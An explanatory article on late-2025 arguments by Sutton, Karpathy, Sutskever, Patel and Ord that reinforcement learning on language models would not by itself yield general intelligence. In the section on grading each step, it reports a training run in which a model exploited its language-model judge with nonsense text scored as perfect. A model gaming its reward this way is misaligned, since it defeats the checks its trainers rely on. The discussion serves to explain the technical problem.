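# Late-2025 claims that scaling reinforcement learning would not produce general intelligence

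## How reasoning models are trained, and what was expected of them in 2025

Reasoning models are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that write out their working at length before answering. AI companies train them with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and a program adjusts it according to a reward for the result. By 2025 much of the visible progress in AI came from this method, and the heads of several companies expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that equals people across most intellectual work, within a few years. Between September and December of that year, five well-known people said publicly that RL on top of language models would not produce AGI by itself, or that it would soon cost too much to scale much further.

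Three of the five helped build the field. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later a senior director of AI at Tesla. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 AlexNet paper, which helped start the current era of neural networks, co-founded OpenAI, and left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer and essayist, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, do not build models.

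### One maths problem, from attempt to update

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more likely in that context. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in this way.

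Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called base models autocomplete and said he had been very surprised that a little further training on sample conversations turned one into an assistant that kept all its knowledge. This further training still teaches the model to imitate people. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains it using only a score for its output, with no text to imitate. Reasoning models were produced using RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the result of each task, such as a maths problem with a known answer or software that has to pass a set of tests.

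Karpathy explained the procedure using a maths problem whose answer, given in the back of the book, is 204. The model picks each token partly at random, so it can attempt the same problem a hundred times and write a hundred different solutions. Each complete attempt, from the prompt to the graded result, is called an episode, or rollout. It contains everything the model wrote, including false starts and revisions. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, ran to as many as 32,000 tokens.

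Next, a program compares each final answer with 204. A match gets a reward of 1, and anything else gets 0. In Karpathy's example, three of the 100 attempts succeed, a pass rate of 3%.

The last step is the policy-gradient update ("policy" is the RL word for whatever chooses the next action, here the model choosing the next token). It makes the tokens of rewarded attempts more likely and those of unrewarded attempts less likely. In a simple version, with $R_i$ the reward of attempt $i$ and $b$ the average reward over all attempts, the program moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance in the direction

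$$\sum_i (R_i - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of attempt $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gave that token, given everything before it. The inner sum is the direction in which changing the model's parameters makes the whole attempt more likely. The factor in front sets the size of the change and whether it makes the attempt more or less likely. With three successes in a hundred attempts, $b$ is 0.03, so the factor is +0.97 for each correct attempt and −0.03 for each wrong one. The updated model then attempts the next batch of problems.

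If all hundred attempts fail, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is why pre-training has to come first. Karpathy learned this early at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent had no pre-training and almost never reached a reward, so it never began to improve. Companies now start from a language model when they train such agents.

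The factor $R_i - b$ is also the same for every token of an attempt, so a wrong turn on the way to a right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Working out which steps caused the result is the problem of credit assignment, and it is the core of Karpathy's complaint that RL is noisy. One remedy is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it will turn out. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece, knows at once that something went wrong, and need not finish the game to learn from it. He added that value functions were not prominent in current practice, and that the training of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 "ostensibly" waited for the final grade. The hedge is fair, since the American companies publish little about their training.

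The procedure is a slow way to learn compared with pre-training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that pre-training computes an error on every token, while RL computes one number, often just success or failure, at the end of a rollout that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model also has to generate those tokens itself, which takes much more computing time than processing existing text.

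### Words for what a model does with its training

Much of the argument in late 2025 was about generalization, meaning good performance on tasks unlike those a model was trained on. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton used the word slightly differently, for any influence that training on one situation has on behaviour in another. In that sense a model always generalizes, and the question is how well.

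Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, offered it as one definition of intelligence. The standard comparison is with a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice. In principle, a learner can be good at either sample efficiency or generalization and poor at the other. For example, a model that needed a million examples to learn algebra might still apply what it learned to physics.

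Continual learning is lasting learning from experience after deployment, as a person learns on the job. The models of 2025 did not have it, because companies fixed the weights before release. They were capable of in-context learning, which is adapting to material in the current prompt without changing the weights. Karpathy likened the prompt to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. A model answers questions about a book chapter much better when the chapter is in the prompt than when it must rely on its training. When the session ends, though, the model loses what it learned there unless someone puts the material into the next prompt.

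### The shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning

For several years the industry improved its models mainly by doing more pre-training. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the site of the research group Oxford AIGI, Ord estimated that pre-training grew about a millionfold from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly a hundredfold with each generation. This growth involved few new scientific ideas. Sutskever said companies liked the approach because it was a low-risk way to invest. He said that training a larger network with more data and computing power gave a better model, and that no one had to think hard about which data to use because they used all of it.

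Then the gains from pre-training became harder to get. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used another ten times as much pre-training compute, and OpenAI soon retired it. Ord took this as a sign that pre-training had stalled. Sutskever was less sure. He thought Google's Gemini team might have found a way to get more out of pre-training, but that the supply of text would eventually run out.

By then OpenAI had found something else to scale. Its first reasoning model, o1, came out in September 2024, with two charts showing that scores on a mathematics contest rose with the amount of RL during training and with the amount of computation the model spent on each answer. Raising performance by increasing computation per answer is called inference scaling. Ord pointed out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the two are connected, because RL teaches a model to use a much longer chain of reasoning productively,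 and that most of the improvement in the early reasoning models came from that extra length. On the contest in OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to about 80%.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 later that year. Ord estimated that RL added only about 1% to the cost of training the first of these models. By July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was showing a chart on which the RL for its Grok 4 had used about as much computing power as the pre-training, and Sutskever had seen the claim online that companies now spent more on RL than on pre-training.

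More RL also meant that companies had to choose what models would practise. An RL environment is a training task together with its checker, and Sutskever had heard that every company had teams that only produced new environments. He suspected that these teams, without quite meaning to, took ideas from the public tests that companies use to compare models. If so, a higher score on those tests is weaker evidence of general ability than it was when companies relied on pre-training, because nobody had chosen the subjects that models learned then.

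### The year of agents

The industry was confident about RL. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2025 report for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel and AJ credited RL with improving models' performance on tests of real software engineering and lowering its cost, and they expected the trend to continue. (Dylan Patel is not Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer.) This progress was supposed to produce agents, which are systems built on a language model that write and run code, search the web and operate software with little supervision. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called 2025 the year of AI agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, traces the same slogan to Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

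Forecasts also put AGI only a few years away. Roytburg (2025) collected several in the Fortune article *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected systems "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030.

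These forecasts concern somewhat different things, and the sceptics meant something different again. Karpathy's test for an agent was whether one would hire it in place of an employee or an intern. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents on 17 October, and heard Karpathy's "decade of agents" the next day. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) noted that the two of them were using "agents" in different senses. Sutskever thought the term AGI itself was misleading because humans would fail the usual standard, since they lack most of the knowledge such a system is supposed to have and make up for it by learning as they go.

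### The statements of September to November 2025

The statements came in this order:

- 19 September: Ord announces his essay for Oxford AIGI on how little a model can learn from each hour of RL.
- 26 September: Sutton tells Patel that language models have no real goals and do not learn from experience.
- 17 October: Karpathy tells Patel that RL is "terrible", if better than what came before, and that agents need about a decade.
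- 20 October: Ord publishes a second essay, on the computing power that further RL would take.
- November: Patel argues on his Dwarkesh Podcast site that RL yields little information per attempt for most of training.
- 25 November: Sutskever tells Patel that models generalize far worse than people and that the field is back in an age of research.

The six pieces are less independent than they look in the list. Three are conversations with Patel, and he wrote a fourth. He calls Ord a friend, and put Ord's point about specialized game-playing systems to Sutton during their interview. The best-known phrase from this period, that language models are a "dead end", comes from Patel's headline for the Sutton episode. Sutton himself said they were "starting in the wrong place".

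The statements contain four separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. Readers at the time tended not to distinguish between them. Roytburg quotes the podcast host John Coogan on the "whiplash" in the technology world after Sutton's statements and then Karpathy's.

Ord and Patel argued that each episode carries too little signal. Taken alone this is a claim about cost, since a company with enough computing power can simply run more episodes. Poor generalization is a different complaint, and Sutskever took care to keep it apart. A value function would make RL more efficient, he said, but whatever one can do with a value function one can also do without it, only more slowly. What he considered fundamental was that models, after all that training, carry so little of it over to new situations. (Sutton agreed that present methods have nothing in them that makes generalization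 good. Ord guessed that thin signal might itself be what makes RL narrow, which would tie the two complaints together, but he offered this as a hypothesis.)

The lack of continual learning was Sutton's main objection and one of Karpathy's. Better training before release would not fix this, because a model could generalize very well and still forget by the next day what a user had explained to it. Sutskever predicted a return to research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and expected the next gains to come from new methods. Karpathy similarly expected perhaps three to five more major changes to the algorithms.

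None of the five claimed that progress in AI would stop. Karpathy used agents every day and said they would get better. Sutton expected systems that learn from experience to outperform language models by a wide margin. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible once AI could learn on the job. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called himself moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. Ord, who came closest to predicting a slowdown, thought the cheap gains from scaling RL were nearly over. But he allowed for one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and for further improvement after that from letting models think longer, which would make each use cost more.

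## Sutton: language models cannot learn from experience

Sutton wants more reinforcement learning than any language model gets. He objects to the earlier training stage, in which a model learns by imitating text, and to ending all learning when a company releases the model.

### Imitation, goals and ground truth

Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that RL is about figuring out what to do, while a language model mimics people. The model learns from text that shows what a person did in some situation, with the implied advice to do the same. Such a model can predict what a person would say, but Sutton doubted that it can predict what will happen, which is what he means by having a world model.

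Patel replied that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond and get a sensible prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well, but he would not call the answer a prediction in any substantive sense, because nothing in the model changes when the user responds differently. He is right about a released model with fixed weights. His case is weaker for training, since the training text contains plenty of conversations and the training program corrects the model whenever it predicts the other speaker badly. Sutton answered that the next token represents what the model itself should say, not how the world responds. That is true of a chatbot in use, but not of all the text it was trained on.

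Sutton follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel proposed that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton disagreed because the model's predictions don't affect which tokens arrive or anything else in the world.

Sutton argued that without a goal, there is also no ground truth. Patel had suggested that pre-training gives a model a prior, a set of initial beliefs that later experience can refine. Sutton's objection was that a prior must be about something that can turn out right or wrong, and nothing in a conversation determines the right thing to say. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its prior beliefs.

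Patel's best counterexample was mathematics. Models trained with RL had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, so they evidently had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was different from the empirical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. He saw working out the consequences of given assumptions as computation, much like planning. His concession narrows the dispute a good deal, because the leading models of autumn 2025 had all gone through RL with verifiable rewards. The argument from missing goals therefore applies to them mainly on tasks that a program cannot check.

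As Sutton sees it, the aim behind language models is to teach the agent everything before release, so that it need not learn anything afterward. He thinks the world is far too big for that, a view he and his colleagues in Alberta call the big world hypothesis. An employee, for example, becomes useful by getting to know particular clients and colleagues, and nobody could have put their preferences into a training set beforehand. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and a former student, he argued that the world must be more complex than any one agent's mind because it contains many other agents. Every agent therefore works with rough approximations and has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

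Patel's summary is stronger than what Sutton said. In his introduction to the interview, Patel wrote that no amount of scaling would be enough, that continual learning would need some new architecture, and that this would make the present approach obsolete. In the interview, Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models would run out of data and lose to systems that learn from experience. He expected such systems to appear and thought they could perform much better. When Patel asked why one could not begin with a language model and add experience later, Sutton answered, "There's never any reason why that has to be bad," but said that in practice it always had been. This is a prediction based on the history of the field, and it leaves open the possibility that the next case will be different.

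### The experiential alternative

Five months before the interview, Silver and Sutton (2025) had predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the next generation of agents would acquire superhuman abilities by learning predominantly from experience. David Silver, once Sutton's doctoral student, led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He and Sutton called the period of language models the era of human data, because the models learn from human-written text and from experts' examples and preferences.

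Sutton defines experience as a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards that lasts as long as the agent does. The agent's knowledge consists of claims about that stream, such as which event follows another or what will happen after a certain action. The agent can therefore test these claims by observing what happens next, without anyone labeling the right answers. The reward can be anything, such as winning for a chess program or nuts for a squirrel. Sutton would also give the agent some reward for understanding its environment better.

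Patel wondered how this could work when rewards are rare. Someone who founds a company may wait ten years to find out whether it succeeded. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a technique he invented, in which an agent learns from changes in its own expectations. After every step it corrects its value function $V(s)$, here the reward it still expects from situation $s$:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\bigr]$$

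Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward at that step, $\gamma$ is a factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets measures the surprise. Suppose a chess player puts her chance of winning at 50%, takes a piece, and now puts it at 70%. No reward has arrived yet, but with $\gamma = 1$ the surprise is +0.2, which immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture.

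The agent also uses everything it observes to learn what Sutton calls a transition model, its beliefs about what each action leads to. Reward is a small but crucial part of what the agent learns from. The RL that companies apply to language models has nothing comparable, since it learns only from the grade.

Sutton's full design is OaK, short for options and knowledge. An OaK agent sets itself sub-problems, learns a way of behaving that solves each one (an option), then learns what each option leads to, so it can plan in large steps such as flying to another city. In a May 2026 lecture on OaK at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy and finding out what it could do with each, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He said nobody could build in every such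 sub-problem beforehand, so the agent has to invent them.

### Two readings of *The Bitter Lesson*

Sutton's bet draws on the history in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which his opponents also often cite. The essay reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that take advantage of computing power are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Building in researchers' own knowledge of chess or vision brought early gains, but methods based on search and learning later overtook this approach as computing became cheaper.

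Many people who build language models believe they are following this advice. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a blog post about the Sutton interview, wrote that the essay is "a bit of biblical text" to them. They ask whether new ideas are "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that they get better with added computation and no further effort. They take it for granted that language models are, because the models improve predictably with computing power.

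Sutton thinks language models follow the advice in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in one respect and contradict it in another. They use enormous amounts of computation, as he recommended, but they do it by absorbing what people have written, and he had advised researchers not to rely on human knowledge. He ended the essay by calling for agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered".

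In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel added on Sutton's behalf that most of the computing power used for a language model goes to running it for users, and that the model learns nothing from this. He called even the RL environments "human furnished playgrounds".

The Sequoia interviewers, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, asked further about human input. Huang asked whether companies could get past the limits of the internet by generating artificial training data, citing self-driving car companies that train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and repair them whenever they turned out to differ from real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator from experience and correct it without help. Javed is right that people do this work at present, but that does not show that it will remain an obstacle, because companies can hire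 people to build environments for any job that is valuable enough.

Sutton does not treat the essay as a law either. He told Patel that it was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next. At MIT he said "we just have to see" whether something else will supersede language models.

### Replies from Patel and Karpathy

About a week after the interview, Patel published a reply to Sutton. He borrowed Sutskever's comparison of pre-training data to fossil fuel. Fossil fuels will run out, he argued, but they were not a dead end, because no society could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He also compared AlphaGo, which started from records of human games, with its successor AlphaZero, which learned from scratch. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman. Patel concluded that human data may be unnecessary in the long run but not harmful, and that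 the first AGI could well start from it.

The Go example supports only half of this. It shows that a system that starts by imitating people can become far better than them. But Go has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, so the example is weak evidence about work that has neither.

Patel also denied that imitation and RL are different in kind. He described next-token prediction as RL with episodes one token long. The mathematics partly bears him out. Give a model a reward of 1 when it picks the true next token $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is $\pi_\theta(y^*)$, the probability it gives that token, and the two methods then move the weights in these directions:

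$$\text{RL: } \pi_\theta(y^*)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-training: } \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*)$$

For a single example, the average RL update points in the same direction as the pre-training update and differs only in size. If the model gives the true token a probability of one in a thousand, the RL update is on average a thousand times smaller, because the model must sample the token before RL can reinforce it. Pre-training works so well as a starting point because it supplies the answer. Sutton dislikes it for the same reason, since nobody supplies the answer in ordinary life.

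Sutton relied heavily on animals in his case against imitation. He said that squirrels do not go to school, and that understanding a squirrel would get researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He also said that infants wave their hands about and see what happens, without anyone showing them which muscles to move. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that a hunter in the Arctic cannot work out alone how to kill a seal and prepare it safely, and has to copy his elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich, but called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error.

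Karpathy thinks the comparison with animals is misleading. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he pointed out that a zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. Evolution built in this ability, so the zebra doesn't have to learn it by trial and error. AI companies can't run evolution, but they can train a network to imitate the internet, which also produces a system with a lot of built-in knowledge and ability. Karpathy therefore called pre-training "crappy evolution." It produces a different sort of intelligence from an animal's, which he calls a ghost because it is entirely digital and mimics the people whose documents it learned from. He suspected that even people use RL mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems.

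Patel, this time speaking for Sutton, objected that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must supply a way of learning and very little knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He said pre-training both fills the model with facts and builds the internal machinery for picking up patterns in a prompt, and only the machinery resembles what evolution provides. He thought the facts might even get in the way, since models rely on them too much and do badly when a task differs from anything on the internet. He would like to strip out most of the facts and keep what he called a cognitive core.

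The zebra example is a good argument against the view that an intelligent agent must start from nothing. It doesn't answer Sutton's other complaint, that language models cannot learn from experience, because a zebra keeps learning all its life. Neither Patel nor Karpathy disputed that complaint. Patel wrote that continual learning is obviously necessary for true AGI and clearly missing from models trained with verifiable rewards, and Karpathy listed its absence among the reasons nobody would hire an agent as an intern.

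### Why companies do not leave the training running

Huang suggested to Sutton and Javed that a company could already update a model's weights after each interaction with a user. Javed agreed that it could, and said that the update would damage what the model already knew. A little algebra shows why. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the model's error on a new example and $L_{\text{old}}$ its error on an old skill. Training on the new example moves each weight $\theta_j$ by $-\alpha\,\partial L_{\text{new}}/\partial\theta_j$. For a small step, the error on the old skill changes by about

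$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha \sum_j \frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

When the two tasks need the same weights to move in opposite directions, the sum is negative and the old skill gets worse. This does little harm in ordinary training, because old and new material are mixed together and the next batch repairs the damage. But an assistant at work gets one stream of experience, perhaps a week of one client's invoices, with no older material to restore its other skills. Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

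A network that trains for a very long time can also lose its plasticity, meaning it gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. Sutton's explanation is that a network's random starting weights give the learning procedure a variety to select from, and training uses up that variety without replacing it. At MIT he said that researchers had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years.

A network that forgot nothing would still need a way to determine what was worth learning. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but a client in an office may say nothing, or may complain months later about something else. Temporal-difference learning can assign credit for a distant result to the steps that led to it, but someone still has to define the result. The agent could instead try to learn from everything it reads and sees, but Patel had heard from researchers that the simplest version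 of this, training the model on all the text it observes, does not work well.

A few systems do update their weights after release. Javed cited the model that the code editor company Cursor uses to complete a programmer's next edit, and its larger model, Composer. As he understood it, Cursor collects data from thousands or perhaps millions of users and makes one update from the batch. A large batch protects the model from forgetting because it covers much of what the model needs to retain. But individual users cannot teach the model anything themselves. Javed said he wanted to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people."

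Sutton's remedy for forgetting is to update different weights at different speeds. The formula above uses the same $\alpha$ for every weight, but in OaK, as Sutton describes it in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), each weight has its own step size $\alpha_j$, which the system also learns. Most step sizes would become tiny, so that a new example hardly changes the weights that old skills depend on, while a few would stay large enough for the system to learn something new. His remedy for lost plasticity is continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. It adds one step to ordinary training, which is to keep adding new units with random weights to the network. Training then determines which of them are useful.

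Companies could not easily add these methods to their existing models. Javed said a model would have to train with them from the beginning, because it has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He also expected results to get worse before they got better, and thought the large companies were too tied to their products to accept that. The evidence for the combination is still thin. Sutton told his MIT audience that reliable continual learning does not exist yet, and that this was the main reason he could show no large-scale example of OaK.

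Patel had suggested an approach closer to existing practice, in which a model would have a tool for fine-tuning itself (training briefly on chosen examples) and RL would reward it for using the tool well on problems too long for its prompt. He said he did not know how well this would work, but would not be surprised if it came close to continual learning. Karpathy was less hopeful, because a model starts from the same point every time someone opens a new session. He thinks people turn the day's events into lasting memory while they sleep, and that a model would need a phase in which it reviews what happened, writes itself practice material and trains on it, perhaps changing only a small set of weights that belongs to one user.

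### What long prompts and memory files replace

Companies have so far relied mostly on the prompt. An assistant can keep written notes about a user and read them at the start of the next session, and prompts can now hold whole books. When Huang told Sutton that today's assistants form memories of her and adapt within a conversation, he replied, "Their weights never change."

The prompt is nonetheless a very good place to keep information. Patel compared storage in the weights with storage in the prompt for the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Spread over the training text, the weights come to about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not what the model has learned, but they fit Karpathy's contrast between working memory and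 hazy recollection. Relying on the prompt for everything would be hard, because at 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes of fast memory for a single user. Karpathy pointed to sparse attention, in which a model consults only part of its prompt at each step, as one way to make very long prompts practical. DeepSeek had just released a model that used it.

A memory file does most of what Sutton asks for when the facts can be written down. It can hold a client's preferences or last month's decisions, and the model will apply them. Javed objects that new text in a prompt only triggers responses the model has already learned. He gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet, and no set of notes could have taught them that. Sutton made a similar point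 about concepts. Training a language model creates many new ones, and he wants that to continue instead of happening once.

How much this matters depends on the job. A new employee in an accounts department mostly needs facts and procedures, many of which can be written down. Someone learning to run clinical trials also acquires judgement that she could not write down. Nobody in these exchanges estimated how much ordinary work is of each kind, though their predictions depend on it. Sutskever's picture of a system that finishes its education on the job also depends on it, as does the later claim by some company leaders that continual learning may not be needed.

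### Sutton in 2026

Sutton has since become more explicit about what language models can do. In a June 2026 speech, covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said that discovery takes variation, evaluation and the retention of whatever works. A model that only generates text produces variations but cannot tell which are good. He listed systems he considers capable of "true creativity and true discovery", including Google DeepMind's mathematical proof program AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Claude Code is a language model whose work the computer can run and test.

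This agrees with what he had told Patel about mathematics, and goes further because programming is a large part of what companies sell. It is hard to reconcile with the best-known version of his view, that everything built on a language model leads nowhere, but it fits the narrower claim that imitation is not enough without a way to evaluate the results.

Sutton started a company called Oak Lab in July 2026, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026). The company, which he co-founded with Javed, hopes one day to build an agent that runs on 20 watts. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put fluent use of language at 20 to 25% of intelligence. He hoped to have a much better form of continual deep learning in the next couple of years. Javed thought that a network with a trillion weights might run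 on 20 watts in five to ten years. Sutton mentioned that he had talked to his interviewers that day about investing, which gave both him and Javed a reason to sound confident.

These are goals for his own laboratory, and missing them would prove nothing about language models. In 2025, Sutton gave no date for his claim about the models and named no task they would fail. He told Patel he was content to be out of step with his field for a long time, perhaps decades.

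## Karpathy: reinforcement learning is noisy and agents need a decade

Unlike Sutton, Karpathy gave a timeline, telling Patel in October 2025 that agents good enough to employ were about a decade away. He does not object to building on language models, and he thinks adding RL to them was a step forward. But he considers RL a very crude way to use a grade to update the model.

### Every token of a correct answer

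In Karpathy's maths example, one of the three correct attempts might open with a half-page false start before the model drops it and reaches 204 another way. The false start still receives the full factor of +0.97. Karpathy said the method almost assumes that every little piece of a successful solution was the correct thing to do, and he called it "terrible" and "noise".

He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". The model works for a minute or more and gets a single number at the end, which the training program applies to everything the model wrote. Ord and Patel have calculated how little information that number carries. Karpathy said a person would never make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and after solving it would review the work and decide which parts had gone well. He saw no equivalent of that review in the language models of the time.

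The word "noise" is well chosen, because the wrong turns tend to cancel out over many attempts. Suppose 20 of the hundred attempts take the same wrong turn, and one of them recovers and gets to 204. The factors of those 20 attempts add up to 0.97 − 19 × 0.03 = +0.40, so this update makes the wrong turn more likely. More generally, if $n_w$ attempts contain the wrong turn $w$ and a share $p_w$ of them succeed, the total push on it is

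$$\sum_{i \text{ contains } w} (R_i - b) = n_w\,(p_w - b),$$

where $R_i$ is again the reward of attempt $i$ and $b$ the average reward. The push was positive because 5% of the attempts with the wrong turn succeeded, against 3% of all attempts. That may be luck. If the wrong turn really leaves only a 2% chance of success, at least one of 20 such attempts will still succeed about a third of the time. Over enough problems the luck evens out and the model learns to avoid the mistake, at the price of a great many attempts. A detour that wastes time without lowering the chance of success is harder to get rid of, since $p_w$ then equals $b$ and the reward does nothing to discourage it.

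Some wrong turns are even worth keeping if the model goes on to correct them, because a model can hardly learn to recover from mistakes using only solutions that contain none. In his review of the year, which Willison (2025) quoted on 19 December, Karpathy writes that RL with verifiable rewards taught models to break problems down and gave them strategies for "going back and forth to figure things out".

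Karpathy told Patel that RL is terrible, but also that everything before it was much worse. Imitation, the earlier method, requires someone to write good examples. With RL, the model can improve on problems for which nobody has written out an expert solution, and it may discover solutions a person would never have found. Karpathy called that incredible but added that "it's still stupid."

### Why grading each step is hard

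Patel asked why companies did not simply grade every step, since the problem with a single final grade was obvious to everyone. Researchers call this process supervision. In the policy-gradient formula it would replace the one factor $R_i - b$ with a separate factor $A_{i,t}$ for each token, or for each step:

$$\sum_i \sum_t A_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t}).$$

A false start could then count against the model even in an attempt that ends at 204.

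The values of $A_{i,t}$ are hard to find automatically. A program can grade a finished solution by comparing two numbers, but there is no reference answer for a half-finished one. One option is to have the model complete the half-finished solution many times and count how often it gets to 204, which gives an estimate of the value function at that point. This takes a lot of compute, since twenty completions from each of 50 steps means a thousand extra runs to grade one attempt. The estimate is also poor at a step where the chance of success is 3%, because twenty completions will more often than not include no successes.

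Karpathy said that many companies were instead trying to use a second language model as a judge. They show it a student's partial solution and the right answer, and ask how well the student is doing. He thought this could work for perhaps 10 or 20 steps of training, but not for 100 or 1,000. A judge has billions of weights, and some of the texts it could read will get absurdly high scores. RL will find those texts because it reinforces whatever raises the score.

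He remembered one such training run, in which the reward came from a judge that read the student's solutions. Training went very well for a while, and then the reward jumped to a perfect score, as if the student had solved all of mathematics. The solutions began sensibly, with something like adding two and three, but then turned into nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh". The judge gave this a 100% chance of being correct. Its training had included nothing like such strings, so it could give them any score.

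The judge's score for a text $y$ is $s(y) = q(y) + e(y)$, where $q$ is the text's true quality and $e$ is the judge's error. Early in training, the student writes ordinary solutions similar to those the judge has learned to grade, so the error is small and a higher score mostly means a better solution. As training continues, the student produces stranger texts, including some with $q$ close to zero and $e$ close to one, which receive the same reward as a perfect proof.

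Patel suggested training judges to be more robust. Karpathy expected that companies were already doing this, for example by adding "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero. But he said the new judge would have other weaknesses, and that the supply of them was infinite. He thought they would probably become harder to find after a few rounds, but he wasn't completely sure, because a judge may have a trillion weights. His figure of 10 to 20 steps is a practitioner's rule of thumb, but it agrees with the experience of DeepSeek, which published more about its method than the American companies did. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists step-by-step grading among the approaches that failed, partly because steps are hard to define and using a model as the grader invites cheating.

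The problem is worse outside mathematics. On a maths problem, a company can grade by the final answer and pay for more attempts. An essay or a business plan has no final answer to check, so a judge may be the only automatic grader available. If RL can train against a judge only for a short time, it is limited in what it can teach a model about such tasks, as well as expensive.

### Reflection and collapse

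Karpathy would prefer a model to learn the way a student does when she goes over an exam. It would review its solution, write new examples based on what it found, and train on them. He would like something similar for reading. He sees a book as a set of prompts for the reader to think through, compare with what she already knows, and perhaps discuss with friends, whereas a language model in pre-training just predicts the next token.

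Karpathy said that if a model wrote its thoughts on a chapter and was trained on them, the text would look great, but the model would get much worse if this training continued. He called the outputs of language models "silently collapsed", meaning that they cover only a tiny part of the possible thoughts about a subject. Asking a model to reflect on the same chapter ten times produces ten versions of the same thing. Similarly, he said, ChatGPT tells only about three jokes. Reading one joke doesn't reveal the problem, because that joke may be perfectly good.

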